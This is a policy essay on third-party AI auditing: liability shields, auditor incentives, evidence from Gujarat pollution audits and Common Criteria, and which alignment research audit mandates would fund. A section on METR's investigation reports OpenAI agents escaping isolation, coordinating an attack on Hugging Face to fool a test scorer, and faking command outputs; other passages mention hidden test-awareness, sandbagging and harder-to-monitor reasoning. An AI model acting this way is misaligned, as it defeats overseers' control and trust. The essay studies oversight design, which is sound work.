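Some states want to use liability to get developers to buy certificates. Under Ohio's House Bill 628, which was still in committee in August, a developer verified by an IVO would be presumed not liable for harm in the category of risk that the IVO had checked. A victim could overcome that presumption only with clear and convincing evidence that the developer had engaged in intentional misconduct, lied to the IVO or hidden risks discovered later. Connecticut has passed a milder version. From July 2027 the state can license up to five IVOs, and their verification will count as evidence in a lawsuit.

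Such a shield creates customers without forcing anyone to buy. Suppose a developer faces a 10% chance of owing $1 billion in damages, an expected cost of $100 million. If a $5 million certificate removes 90% of that liability, it saves the developer an expected $90 million, so the developer would buy it.

Suppose that $20 million of research would halve the chance of harm. Without the shield, the research would save the developer $50 million in expected liability, so it would be worth funding. With the shield, the developer has only $10 million of expected liability left, and halving that would save only $5 million. The developer therefore buys the certificate and skips the research. The expected harm to everyone else stays at $100 million, whereas liability without the shield would have reduced it to $50 million.

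The result reverses if the IVO refuses to certify a model until the developer has done the research. The certificate and the research together cost $25 million and save $95 million. A shield can therefore give developers a strong reason to pay for research when the standard is high, but it removes a reason to do so when the standard is low. With five competing IVOs, developers could also shop for a lenient one. Ohio's version is the riskier of the two because even a careless assessment would protect the developer.

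Congress has also considered shielding IVOs from liability, in the June draft of the Great American AI Act (Zweifel-Keegan, *A view from DC*). There is a reasonable case for a shield, since a single lawsuit over a catastrophe could bankrupt any IVO, and few firms would enter the market at that risk. But an IVO that can't be sued for a careless assessment has less reason to pay for a careful one, so more of its incentive would have to come from the threat of losing its licence.

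Insurance discounts seem a better reward for certification than immunity. CSIS suggests that California's insurance commissioner could encourage insurers to charge less for certified systems. Developers would still have a reason to get certified, but if an insurer gave a discount for a worthless certificate and the model failed, the insurer would bear the loss, whereas under Ohio's shield the victims would.

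## When do audits become box-ticking?

Under Ohio's bill, a developer could shop for the most lenient verifier and get the same legal protection as a developer that chose the strictest. Most audit markets allow this, because the audited company chooses and pays its own auditor.

### Why auditors go easy on clients

Suppose an AI auditor makes $2 million a year in profit from one developer and expects to keep the contract for five years. If an unfavourable report would make the developer switch auditors, writing one costs the auditor $10 million. A false pass is risky too. If its exposure would cost the auditor $50 million in future business, an auditor that thinks only of profit will report honestly when

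d × $50 million > $10 million

where d is the chance of exposure, so d has to exceed 20%. Illinois forbids fees that depend on the result, but this doesn't remove the problem. The developer can pay this year's fee in full and hire someone else next year.

Price competition has the same effect, since a developer that only needs a document for the regulator will buy the cheapest one. Developers can also influence what an assessor finds by deciding when to bring one in. The Frontier Model Forum (2025), an industry body, describes its members engaging assessors at the "times and depths" most likely to give meaningful results. This freedom is sensible for a developer that wants to learn something, but one that doesn't could use it to keep the assessor away from difficult questions.

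For this reason, Charlie Bullock objects to Anthropic's draft bill, which would let evaluators certify themselves. *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* (Hashim, 2026) quotes his prediction of "the least bothersome audits available at the lowest possible price point". The draft would never allow the Commerce Department to set standards for evaluators, so the department could not step in if Bullock is right.

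Concern for reputation is most likely to keep auditors strict when a company buys an audit voluntarily, because the company wants to persuade somebody, such as a customer or an insurer, and gains nothing from an auditor that nobody trusts. A mandate brings in companies that only want to satisfy the law, and they are better off with a lenient auditor. Reputation can also fail as a safeguard even when the auditor is a major firm. Arthur Andersen earned about $25 million for auditing Enron in 2000 and another $27 million for consulting. The firm lost its reputation and collapsed in 2002 after Enron's fraud came out, but that was too late to help Enron's investors. AI auditors have less to lose than Andersen did. According to Fathom's *Who Evaluates the Evaluators?*, other assurance professions took decades to build the institutions that make them credible.

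The other reply is licensing. The FRONTIER Act would let the government revoke an auditor's licence, and SB 813, which California's legislature passed in August, requires the state to certify IVOs by January 2028 (Stan, 2026, *California is deciding who may verify AI*). In the calculation above, a licence raises the cost of exposure, but it does little if d is close to zero, because somebody still has to find out that a pass was false.

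### How much should a pass raise confidence?

Imagine 100 developers, of which 80 have adequate safeguards. Auditors pass 95% of the adequate ones, or 76. If f is the share of inadequate developers that also pass, the chance that a developer with a pass is really adequate is

P(adequate | pass) = (0.8 × 0.95) / (0.8 × 0.95 + 0.2 × f)

Suppose 80 of 100 developers are adequate, and auditors pass 76 of them. If the auditors also pass 20% of the inadequate developers, another four get through, and a pass raises confidence that a developer is adequate from 80% to 95%. If they pass 90% of the inadequate developers, another 18 get through, and a pass raises confidence only to 81%. In that case, the developers would have paid for 100 audits from which the public learned almost nothing new.

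A failed audit also means less when auditors are lenient. In the second case only six developers fail, and four of them are adequate.

Nobody outside can see f. The auditors pass 80 developers in the first case and 94 in the second, but strict auditors could also pass 94 if nearly every developer were careful. To tell lax auditing from a careful industry, someone has to independently recheck some of the developers.

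### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

Economists did this for factories in the Indian state of Gujarat. Since 1996, heavily polluting plants there have had to hire private auditors to measure their emissions and report to the state regulator. Auditors were licensed, audit teams needed new certification every two years, a firm could audit the same plant for at most three years in a row, and the regulator could strike off anyone who filed false reports.

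The system still worked badly. Plants said they paid about $480 on average for an audit, but a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind, cost around $800. At that price, many auditors were probably not taking all the measurements.

Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the regulator to test a different system. They took 473 plants and randomly put about half of them under new rules:

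- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use that auditor.
- A central fund paid the auditor a flat fee of about $900, enough to cover the work and a small profit.
- Engineering colleges, which never audited such plants themselves, returned unannounced to repeat 20% of the readings, usually within two weeks.
- In the second year, the more accurate half of the auditors earned $1,050 per audit and the least accurate quarter $700.

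Near the end, the same colleges took unannounced readings at plants under the old rules. The auditors had reported 7% of these plants as over the legal limit for soot and dust from boilers, but the colleges found 59% over it. About 73% of the auditors' readings fell just below the limit, between 75% and 100% of it, compared with 19% of the colleges'. The auditors seem to have made up numbers that would pass without looking suspicious.

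The new rules cut false reports of compliance by about 80%. Audit firms that worked under both systems at the same time reported more honestly at the plants with the new rules, so the improvement came from the incentives and not from recruiting better firms.

The results also give a rough value for f. At plants under the old rules, 56% of the colleges' readings across all pollutants were within the limit, compared with 85% of the auditors'. If the auditors never failed a clean reading, they passed about 65% of the dirty ones, so f was about 65%. A pass then raised the chance that a reading was really clean from 56% to 66%. Under the new rules, the same calculation gives an f of about 14%, and a pass raised the chance from 62% to 92%.

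Pollution fell too, by 0.21 standard deviations on average. This figure depends partly on a few extremely dirty plants under the old rules, and drops to 0.14 if the researchers cap the most extreme readings. The share of readings within the limit hardly changed, because the improvement came from the worst polluters, which had the most to fear from the regulator. It threatened to close plants or cut off their power in over 70% of cases where pollution was more than ten times the limit, but in under 10% of cases where it was less than 1.5 times the limit.

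Duflo and colleagues tested the new rules as a package, so they can't say how much each part contributed. Reported pollution jumped when the accuracy bonus began, which suggests the bonus had its own effect, but they did not assign it at random. They followed the plants for only two years, and warn that the people doing the second readings might eventually collude with the auditors. Their study is still the best evidence available that changing who chooses and pays an auditor can change what the auditor reports. In every audit market they knew of, the audited company hired its auditor directly.

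Some of this carries over to AI. A second team could repeat an auditor's tests of how often a coding agent switches off security checks, and would catch an auditor that had skipped the work. But the engineering colleges knew how to measure soot, whereas a second team looking for a hidden goal would have the same inadequate methods as the first, and the two could easily agree on a wrong answer.

### Common Criteria

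Common Criteria, an international standard for certifying the security of products such as operating systems and smart-card chips, is a closer comparison for AI because its evaluators have to judge software. The vendor describes what its product should protect against and pays a licensed private laboratory to check the product against that description. A government body then issues a certificate at one of seven levels. From July 2002, American agencies had to buy evaluated products for their national security systems, so vendors that wanted this business had to pay for evaluations.

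The certificates they bought were sometimes of little use. Windows 2000 received a level 4 certificate in October 2002, for a set of requirements that assumed well-behaved users and only casual attempts to break in. Ten months later, the Blaster worm spread around the world through a flaw in Windows 2000 and its successor. The certificate was still accurate, because it didn't cover determined attackers. A compliance audit in Illinois has the same weakness, since the auditor checks compliance with a framework that the developer writes.

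Ross Anderson, a security engineer at Cambridge, predicted in *Why Information Security Is Hard* (2001) that vendors who paid for evaluations would shop around for the least demanding laboratory. Under the older American system, the government had evaluated the products it was going to rely on. Laboratories could lose their licences, but Anderson had worked on about half a dozen disputed cases, and the process had not worked satisfactorily in any of them. Because all of these cases were disputed, they are weak evidence about the typical certificate.

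Strict evaluation can also miss a serious flaw. In 2017, Nemec, Sys and colleagues showed in *The Return of Coppersmith's Attack* that widely used Infineon chips had for years been generating encryption keys so weak that an attacker could work out the secret key from the public one. The chips had been certified at level 5 or higher. Estonia had to suspend the digital certificates on about 760,000 identity cards. Cryptographers outside the process had missed the flaw too, so the failure doesn't imply that the laboratory went easy on its client.

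Some evidence supports the certificates. The GAO reported in 2006 that evaluations had uncovered flaws that vendors then fixed, but that the programme had no good measures of whether it improved security. The *sec-certs* study by Janovsky, Jancar and colleagues matched certificates to public records of vulnerabilities and found that certain security requirements were associated with fewer and less severe vulnerabilities. This is only a correlation, and it may arise because careful vendors choose demanding requirements.

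The United States later moved to standard requirements and prescribed tests for each type of product. Vendors can no longer write their own easy set of claims, and laboratories have less room to be lenient. But laboratories that follow prescribed tests also have little reason to develop better ones. Few vendors have paid for the highest level of evaluation, which requires formal proofs about the design, since the mandate accepted much less and most had no reason to go further.

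### METR's investigation at OpenAI

A prominent outside investigation in AI has already taken place without a law requiring it. The main attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face began on July 8, 2026 and peaked between July 11 and 13. According to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026), Hugging Face disclosed the breach on July 16. OpenAI contacted it the next day as a worried customer and learned only on July 20 that its own agents were responsible.

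OpenAI then invited two METR employees and a Redwood researcher, who worked at its offices for six days. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes what they found. OpenAI had meant to keep the agents isolated, but about 1,200 of them communicated through an improvised message board, where they left more than 70,000 messages and files. Around 700 joined the attack, mostly, it seems, to learn how to fool the automated scorer of a cybersecurity test. The investigation was clearly not box-ticking, since its report embarrassed OpenAI and a checklist could hardly have produced these findings.

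The investigators had unusually good access. OpenAI gave them about 1,300 transcripts, including the agents' unedited reasoning, and they questioned nine of its researchers. OpenAI chose the first 285 or so by searching for signs of the intrusion, then supplied a much larger set after METR pointed out the gaps. METR then traced 100 random messages back to their senders and concluded that its transcripts covered the agents behind more than 95% of the relevant activity. Any auditor who has to rely on evidence selected by a client could use the same check.

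The scope was much narrower. METR and OpenAI agreed on seven questions about the period from June 26 to July 13. The investigators did not examine how the behaviour had arisen in training, whether it was part of a wider pattern, whether OpenAI's safeguards worked, or whether its planned fixes would help. A regulator deciding whether to let OpenAI continue would need answers to most of these. METR had not seen OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* before publication, and checking its claims was outside the agreed scope. The report says METR's assessment informed OpenAI's own analysis, which could make a reader think METR had endorsed that analysis.

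OpenAI could also remove any non-public information. It let METR publish only 30 excerpts of the agents' raw reasoning, while the private version had more than 100. But METR could say where it had to leave out something important, and it stated that nothing else important to its conclusions was missing.

METR took no fee, but it used about $400,000 of free credits for OpenAI's models. The free credits seem a smaller problem than METR's reliance on OpenAI's cooperation. METR needed OpenAI to raise its usage limits tenfold, to 400 million tokens (pieces of text) a minute, and to switch off safety filters that blocked the analysis. An investigator paying for its own usage would still have had to ask for both.

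METR also used the credits to run GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models that took part in the attack, because three people could not read so many long transcripts. METR found that this model often adopted the point of view of the agents it was reviewing, and could not rule out that the model had lied. Unlike the chimneys that Gujarat's auditors measured, the agents could also tamper with the evidence, and they faked the output of some commands in about 7% of the transcripts. METR found only small, obvious tests of this technique, but a successful forgery would have been harder to spot.

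In a footnote to the report, METR says that it depends on good relationships with AI companies and knew a harsh report might discourage them from inviting investigators in future. It admits that this affected judgment calls in drafting, editing and redaction, although it stands by its conclusions. METR felt this pressure even though it was not paid a fee and its reputation gives it a strong reason to be honest. Commercial auditors, with less of a reputation and more at stake, would presumably feel it more.

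A comment on the LessWrong version, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning*, blamed OpenAI for its restrictive terms. The commenter wanted companies to give investigators the kind of access the National Transportation Safety Board has after American air crashes, and suggested requiring it by law for incidents above some level of severity. This seems right for serious incidents. Cost is no obstacle, since five such investigations a year would use only about $2 million of computing.

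### Which remedies fit the evidence?

Frontier companies began calling for embedded evaluators, outsiders who would work inside the company, in September 2026. More than 100 researchers and others responded with a letter, the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026). Its five conditions would improve on both METR's terms and the Illinois law:

| Condition in the letter | METR's work at OpenAI | Illinois audit |
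|---|---|---|
| No pay that depends on the findings, and no other major business with the company | No fee, but free credits | The law forbids such fees and financial interests |
| Several evaluators with different expertise | One joint team | One auditor is enough |
| Publication, with redactions only for a few set reasons | Full report, but OpenAI could redact anything non-public | A summary and a redacted copy |
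| Protection from retaliation, including secure funding | METR relied on companies' goodwill | The developer can hire another auditor next year |
| The same access as senior staff | Transcripts and interviews, but no direct access to OpenAI's systems | All materials the auditor reasonably needs |

The letter calls for funding that would continue after an unflattering report, which addresses the pressure METR described. But it doesn't call for someone other than the developer to choose the evaluator, which was one of the main changes in Gujarat. If a regulator collected a fee from every developer and assigned the auditors, an auditor would no longer lose business by writing an unfavourable report. In the calculation at the start of this section, the $10 million would fall to zero, so even a small chance of exposure would make honest reporting more profitable.

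With only a few auditors, random assignment would sometimes send a developer to a weak one, but no auditor could win clients by being weak. Learning how a frontier developer works takes time, so assignments should probably last several years. Duflo and colleagues suggest longer terms for complex audits, such as financial audits.

In *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026), the Center for Democracy and Technology, an American advocacy group, sets out eight conditions for effective assessment and warns that a badly designed system could protect AI companies more than people. The group's chief technologist, Miranda Bogen, also signed the letter. Its example is a 2021 New York City law on audits of AI hiring tools, which seems to have been too narrow to change what employers do. Wright and colleagues checked 391 employers for *Null Compliance* (2024) and found published audits from only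 18. Many of the others may have broken no rule, because the law lets employers decide for themselves whether it covers their tools. Neither central payment nor random assignment would help if a company never has to buy an audit.

The Center for Democracy and Technology's companion piece, *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026), points out that AI evaluations often fail to measure what the assessors intended, a problem that no contract can solve. Independence makes an auditor willing to report a problem, but the auditor also has to be able to find it.

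A regulator could measure that ability by planting problems. Duflo and colleagues cite a theoretical proposal in which the person paying for an inspection secretly changes something and checks whether the inspector reports it. For AI, a separate team could train models to have known flaws and mix them in with the ordinary models that auditors receive. The share of flawed models that passed would be a direct estimate of f. If an auditor passed four of 20 flawed models, the estimate would be 20%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 6% to 44%, so the regulator would need many more models to rank auditors reliably. An auditor might also find planted flaws more easily than natural ones. The regulator would still have an estimate it now lacks, and it would have to pay somebody to build the flawed models.

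Embedding auditors has its own drawbacks. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who has audited about 30 AI companies, says auditors mainly need access to people, because a million documents can be as useless as none (Krywko 2026, *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*). But he fears that auditors who share an office and Friday drinks with the staff will find it hard to criticise them. Both points seem right, and rotating the auditors would reduce the second problem. But Gujarat already limited each audit firm to three years with a plant, so rotation does little if the company still picks the next auditor.

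Embedded auditors might also see a better-behaved model than customers do. Researchers at the nonprofit Transluce found that frontier models answered somewhat more cautiously when they believed they were talking to an AI company's staff. The effects were small on average, but embedded auditors should still run at least some tests from an ordinary customer's account.

A LessWrong post, *Notes on axes of variation in third party risk assessment*, describes an auditor's dilemma when a company refuses access. If the auditor makes its best guess, companies with something to hide gain by refusing. If it marks the company down, its ratings stop being honest estimates of risk. A law could avoid this dilemma by making refusal an offence, as the FRONTIER Act would, and leaving the auditor to report what it knows. The post also calls it "evidence-laundering" when an assessor reports that things look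 fine based on private facts it doesn't disclose. A second auditor with access to the same facts could reduce that risk even when the public can't see them.

None of these remedies makes a developer act on what the auditor finds. Gujarat's moderately dirty plants also got more honest audits, but they rarely faced serious penalties, and the researchers found no clear fall in their pollution.

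## Which alignment research would mandates fund?

Even an honest auditor can only sell evidence that somebody knows how to produce. A mandate could therefore bring plenty of work to people who test models and none to people who study why models have the goals they have. How the money divides depends on what the law requires:

| Kind of research | A compliance audit would buy | An adequacy assessment would buy | A safety case would buy |
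|---|---|---|---|
| Behavioural evaluation | A check that the promised tests took place | New tests that the assessor designs | Evidence that test results predict behaviour in use |
| Monitoring | A check of logs and incident reports | Trials of how much the monitors miss | Evidence that monitors act before serious harm |
| Interpretability (reading a model's internal workings) | Nothing, unless the developer promised to use it | A second opinion where a model may recognise tests | Evidence that the model has no hidden goal |
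| Formal guarantees | Nothing, unless the developer promised them | Proofs about the software around the model | Proofs of what the model cannot do |
| Theory of goals and agency | Nothing | Very little | Reasons to expect good behaviour in new situations |

### Behavioural tests

Behavioural testing is the most mature of the five and the easiest to buy. Nonprofits such as METR and Apollo Research already test frontier models, and a consultancy could run the simpler tests. A compliance audit requires little new research into behavioural testing, but an assessor who must judge whether the developer's tests were good enough has a reason to write better tests.

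AI is making some of this work much cheaper. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) built automated researchers from Claude Opus 4.8 and assigned each one a failure that public benchmarks can measure, such as deception. Each one searched the literature, proposed a training method, trained a model for about half an hour on one chip, and tried to improve the score. Across ten failures, the best automated methods beat those of 28 experienced researchers, who had up to eight hours each. The gains carried over to larger models and to a benchmark that the automated researchers had not trained on.

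This is good news for safety, but it weakens any mandate that relies on public benchmarks. If a developer can raise its score cheaply with AI, it has no reason to pay an outside researcher. A test that the developer hasn't seen is still worth paying for, and an assessor who keeps writing such tests could sell them every year.

### Monitoring

The Illinois law gives developers some reason to spend on monitoring. Under the engrossed text from the Illinois General Assembly, a developer has 72 hours to report a model that deceives the developer to get around its controls or monitoring. This applies if the deception happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. Large developers must also send the state a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, by default every three months.

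But the 72-hour reporting period starts only when the developer has enough facts to believe that an incident occurred, so a developer with poor monitors will have less to report. A compliance auditor would find that developer's records in order, but an adequacy assessor could test the monitors by planting bad behaviour and counting how much of it they miss.

The simplest monitors read a model's written reasoning, and they are becoming less reliable. Lindsey (2026) reports in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. OpenAI has found that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. Developers will increasingly need monitors that read a model's internal activations, the numbers it computes on the way to an answer. They will probably build most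 of these monitors themselves, because the monitors have to run inside their systems. Outsiders are better placed to sell tests of whether the monitors work.

### Interpretability

Activations are long lists of numbers that people can't interpret by reading them. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes training a pair of models to translate them. One model describes the activations in ordinary language, and the other tries to reconstruct the numbers from that description alone. Training rewards close reconstructions, so the description has to carry information about the activations. It can still be wrong in places, because training doesn't directly reward true explanations.

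Anthropic used the method to audit Claude Opus 4.6 before release and found cases where the model believed it was being tested but did not say so. This finding is relevant to step 3 of the coding agent's safety case but, like the figures for Mythos 5.2, does not show how much the suspicion changed the model's behaviour. In a separate exercise with a deliberately misaligned model, AI auditors with the translator did better than those without it. Auditors can therefore use the method to decide where to look, but nobody can yet use it to rule out a hidden goal.

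Fraser-Taliente and colleagues published their training code and some trained translators for open models, so an outside auditor can learn the technique for free. But using it on a closed model requires the model's activations, which only the developer has. A law that gave auditors access to activations might create more business for independent interpretability researchers than a law that required developers to use interpretability.

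### Guaranteed safe AI

In 2024, David Dalrymple and colleagues proposed a framework called guaranteed safe AI, which aims for quantitative proof that an AI system is safe. Ammann's *Safeguarded AI* describes three necessary components that Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) is working on: a mathematical model of the system and its surroundings, a specification of acceptable behaviour, and a certificate, which is checkable evidence that the system meets the specification.

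For an AI that helps run a power grid, one kind of certificate is a function V that gives every state of the grid a danger score. The score is never negative, it is at least 1 in any blackout, and on average it never rises from one step to the next:

E[V(next state)] ≤ V(present state)

The chance of ever having a blackout is then at most V(starting state). If the grid starts with a score of 0.001, the risk is at most one in 1,000. Finding such a function can be very hard, but checking it is much easier, so people can let an AI search for one without trusting the AI, though they still have to trust the mathematical model of the grid.

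The certificate has the advantage of limiting what the AI can do whatever its goals are, including hidden ones. It suits a power grid far better than a coding agent on the open internet, because engineers can describe the grid's states, but nobody could write down a danger score for "serious harm" there.

ARIA's *Developing a 'Safeguarded AI' programme with guaranteed safety standards* (2024) describes the original plan to use advanced AI to help build a "gatekeeper" that would keep other AI agents within agreed limits. ARIA hoped that successful demonstrations would build a consensus, in effect something like a mandate, that powerful AI should only operate behind such gatekeepers.

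ARIA changed the plan in November 2025. According to ARIA (2025), frontier models had improved faster than expected, and the programme's director now thought it more likely than not that no team would win the planned machine-learning contract. ARIA moved the £18 million for that work into tools for mathematical modelling and proof. Ammann writes that timely international agreement on gatekeepers had also become less likely, so the programme now aims to make society more resilient, starting with cybersecurity. The programme ends in late 2027, just before the Illinois audits begin.

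Once it looked unlikely that gatekeepers would be required, ARIA turned to things organisations already want, such as secure software. Formal methods are fairly mature in that area. An American military research programme had put formally verified software, including the core of an operating system, on a helicopter that could carry a crew, and the software withstood sustained attempts to break in. The obstacle was that proofs for larger systems take a lot of effort, which AI should reduce.

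Verification firms like those that serve railways and aviation could sell AI developers similar products, such as a proof that an agent can't escape its test environment. OpenAI's agents escaped theirs, and a misconfiguration connected Anthropic's to the real internet. A proof would help in such cases only if it covered the configuration as well as the code.

### Theory of goals and agency

A theory that predicted which goals a model would acquire from training would help every auditor, but researchers would have nothing to sell until they had developed it. It would probably come from universities and nonprofits such as RESI and Resolution.

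evhub (2025), in *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, adapted from a document for colleagues at Anthropic, considers most current language models pretty well aligned but remains very worried about future ones. If this is right, auditors who examine today's models will mostly report good results, and developers will see no gap that they need a theory to fill. The theory is worth most for models that don't exist yet, and no audit covers those. A strict safety-case rule might pay for some of it, but, as the earlier calculation showed, only if developers expected the rule to stay strict for about a decade.

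### What a stricter audit would cost

Laws could also demand more from audits without requiring a safety case. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which indicate how much confidence an audit deserves:

| Level | Length | Rough cost | Main evidence | What it could still miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Weeks to a few months | $300,000–$600,000 | Tests from outside the model, documents, some interviews | Any deliberate concealment |
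| AAL-2 | Months | $1 million or more | Repeats of the developer's own tests, samples of logs, interviews across the company | Sophisticated fraud, secret training runs |
| AAL-3 | Several years | Several million dollars a year | Full access to models' internals, continuous monitoring | Collusion, compromised monitoring or hardware |
| AAL-4 | Continuous | Several million dollars a year | Tamper-evident logs, inspection of chips, surprise visits | Entirely new ways to cheat |

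They call the costs very uncertain. In January, they considered AAL-1 achievable immediately and expected AAL-2 to be ready by mid-2026. They thought AAL-3 might follow in early 2027 and AAL-4 in late 2027, but only with large investments. They recommend AAL-1 as a minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. The lead author works at AVERI, a nonprofit that promotes such audits.

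The Illinois law doesn't require a particular AAL, and an auditor could probably comply by reading documents and interviewing staff, without testing a model. If seven developers each bought an AAL-1 audit every year, they would spend a total of $2.1 million to $4.2 million a year. AAL-2 audits would raise the total to at least $7 million, and AAL-3 audits would raise it to about $35 million if each cost $5 million a year. At that price, an AAL-3 audit would cost a developer more than the Illinois fine.

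Requiring higher levels would fund some alignment research. At AAL-2, auditors would use the model's internals to look for sandbagging, which is when a model deliberately does badly on a test. At AAL-3, they would study those internals comprehensively. But the levels mostly measure how hard it would be for the company to deceive the auditor. Even AAL-3 has known gaps, including undiscovered weaknesses in the best alignment techniques, so an honest company could pass and still be wrong about its model.

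Moving from AAL-3 to AAL-4 would mainly fund research on cryptography and hardware inspection. This verification research is valuable and could help the United States and China check each other's compliance with an AI agreement, but it reveals little about a model's goals. Brundage and colleagues ask philanthropists, governments and AI companies to fund the research that AAL-3 and AAL-4 need, so they evidently don't expect audit fees to cover it.

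### Should the law require methods that aren't ready?

Anthropic's Dario Amodei argued in 2025 that interpretability was too undeveloped for a mandate because it was unclear what a law should require companies to do. He preferred requiring companies to disclose how they use it before releasing a model, so that they could learn from each other and the public could see which were more careful. *Catalytic Regulation* (Arbel, 2026) makes a broader case for waiting. Arbel, a law professor at the University of Alabama, thinks AI doesn't yet have its equivalent of the three-point seat belt, and wants governments to reward safety research first so that later mandates have something to require.

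Supporters of requiring interpretability now base their case on the catalytic converter, which carmakers adopted only because the law forced them to. Developers can use interpretability when it suits them and stop when it doesn't, and they have already become less ambitious. Lindsey writes that Anthropic's team once aimed mainly at a full understanding of neural networks and now concentrates on research likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, Smith describes a similar change that Google DeepMind's team had made a year earlier. Supporters of a mandate can reasonably say that ambitious interpretability will never be ready if the companies best able to develop it have moved on.

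The comparison with cars has the weakness discussed earlier, that a regulator could measure exhaust but can't measure alignment. A regulator could test interpretability tools on models with planted goals, but even a tool that did well might be a poor basis for blocking releases. Imagine one that finds 80% of hidden goals and raises a false alarm on 10% of sound models. If one model in 100 really has a hidden goal, the chance that an alarm is right is

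(0.01 × 0.8) / (0.01 × 0.8 + 0.99 × 0.1) ≈ 7%

The regulator would stop about 12 sound models for every bad one. The same tool would be very useful for deciding which models to investigate further.

Amodei seems right that a law shouldn't prescribe interpretability today, but disclosure alone is too weak. A better rule would require developers to show whether a model behaves differently when it detects signs of a test, and let them choose the method. Interpretability researchers would then have customers if their tools worked better than the alternatives. The regulator could accept partial answers at first and publish the date when it would require fuller ones, giving suppliers time to improve their tools. Like every other version of the mandate, this depends on a regulator that can recognise a bad answer.

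### Would audits take researchers away from deeper work?

If the supply of researchers is nearly fixed in the short run, as Jaffe and Palmer pointed out, audits could draw people away from theory. Nobody seems to have measured this effect in alignment, but the audit prices give a rough idea of its size.

If a researcher costs $300,000 a year and auditors spend all their fees on staff, seven AAL-2 audits would employ about 23 people. Many of them would be lawyers, accountants and security experts who would not have worked on theory anyway. Seven AAL-3 audits at $5 million each would employ about 117 people, which could matter much more in a small field. The Illinois law is therefore unlikely to draw many researchers away from theory, but a sudden national requirement for deep audits could.

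Interpretability researchers have also moved towards practical work without a legal duty. Lindsey's reasons for the shift include the need to investigate misbehaviour that has already happened. If fewer people work on ambitious interpretability in 2029, it will be hard to tell how much audits contributed to the decline.

Auditing could help deeper research by uncovering failures for theorists to explain and by creating jobs that give people a reason to enter the field. Automated researchers may also take over some of the measurable work. Chen and colleagues distinguish this work from problems where people struggle to judge whether an answer is good, such as getting a model to reveal what it knows. Human researchers could spend more time on those problems if AI handled the measurable work.

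The larger risk is probably that donors will cut their grants because they think audits now pay for alignment. Theory could then lose its main source of money and gain almost nothing from the audits. A 10% cut to grants the size of Resolution's would remove $16 million, more than twice what seven AAL-2 audits would bring in at $1 million each.

### Is 2028 too late?

The Illinois law takes effect on January 1, 2027, but Levi and colleagues note that the audits don't start until a year later. The audit provision in the engrossed text sets no deadline for finishing an audit, so the first audit reports could come well into 2028. The state's first report on whether to change the law is due on January 1, 2029.

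The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, expects the most important developments before then. Its *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, November 10, 2026) forecasts that a "superhuman AI researcher" will probably arrive in 2027 unless companies deliberately slow down. The term roughly means AI good enough that a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI. The update also gives a 35–65% chance that AI will be better than top experts at virtually everything before 2028.

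Lifland and colleagues rely mainly on METR's estimate that Anthropic is making progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, with AI responsible for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. They take this to mean that AI alone speeds up progress by a factor of 1.7, which matches 2^0.8. But METR would not have been surprised by any total speedup between 1.3 and 3, so with the same 80% share, AI's contribution could be anywhere from 1.2 to 2.4. The group's simple extrapolations give dates between July 2027 and mid-2028, and its fuller model gives a median as early as February 2027. The group published quickly and warns that the modelling may contain errors.

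The group's earlier forecast was too fast. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, found that measurable progress in 2025 ran at about 65% of the pace in their scenario. They later revised that figure to about 75%. If the new forecast is too fast by the same factor, an AI that they expect at the end of 2027 would arrive between May and August 2028, when the first Illinois audits might just be finishing. This correction is crude, since the new forecast uses newer data and different methods.

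In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) also expect AI to keep improving quickly, but they think the speed of human and organisational change will limit its effects. They distinguish tasks with easily checked answers from open-ended research. When they had frontier agents write research papers, expert reviewers "unambiguously rejected" the papers. If progress depends on open-ended research, Illinois auditors could see several generations of models before AI replaces human researchers. But Kapoor and colleagues want society to rely less on alignment and more on resilience, so their view doesn't necessarily favour spending more on alignment audits.

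The disagreement matters a great deal for theory but little for behavioural tests, because a supplier can prepare a test within months. A five-year theory programme that waited for the audits to create demand in 2028 would end in 2033, which may be soon enough if Kapoor and colleagues are right but far too late if the AI Futures Project is right. Funding that could start in 2027 would be more useful under either view.

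### Other ways to pay

Tax credits are the easiest alternative to add to what developers already do. Arbel models his proposal on the American tax credit for research on rare-disease drugs, which he argues redirected the money of companies that were already rich. He thinks AI safety needs the same push because OpenAI promised its safety team 20% of the computing power it had secured but gave it only 1–2%.

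The credit would have to be large, though. In the opening example, a $5 million project was worth only $1 million to the developer, so the government would have to cover more than 80% of the cost. Arbel admits that safety research is hard to tell apart from other AI research, but doubts that companies would bother to exploit this for a modest subsidy. That seems optimistic, because a developer could claim the money just by relabelling work it had already planned.

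He also suggests a credit of perhaps 10% for customers who use certified AI. On $20 billion of sales, this would cost the government $2 billion a year, more than 12 times Resolution's grant. Developers would have a strong reason to get certified, but how much research they bought would depend entirely on the standard for certification.

Procurement avoids this expense, because the government has to buy AI anyway. Arbel would give safer companies priority for federal contracts, and Brundage and colleagues want contracts to require audits, especially in health and defence. But a government department without expert staff like those at the Paris metro would probably buy behavioural tests.

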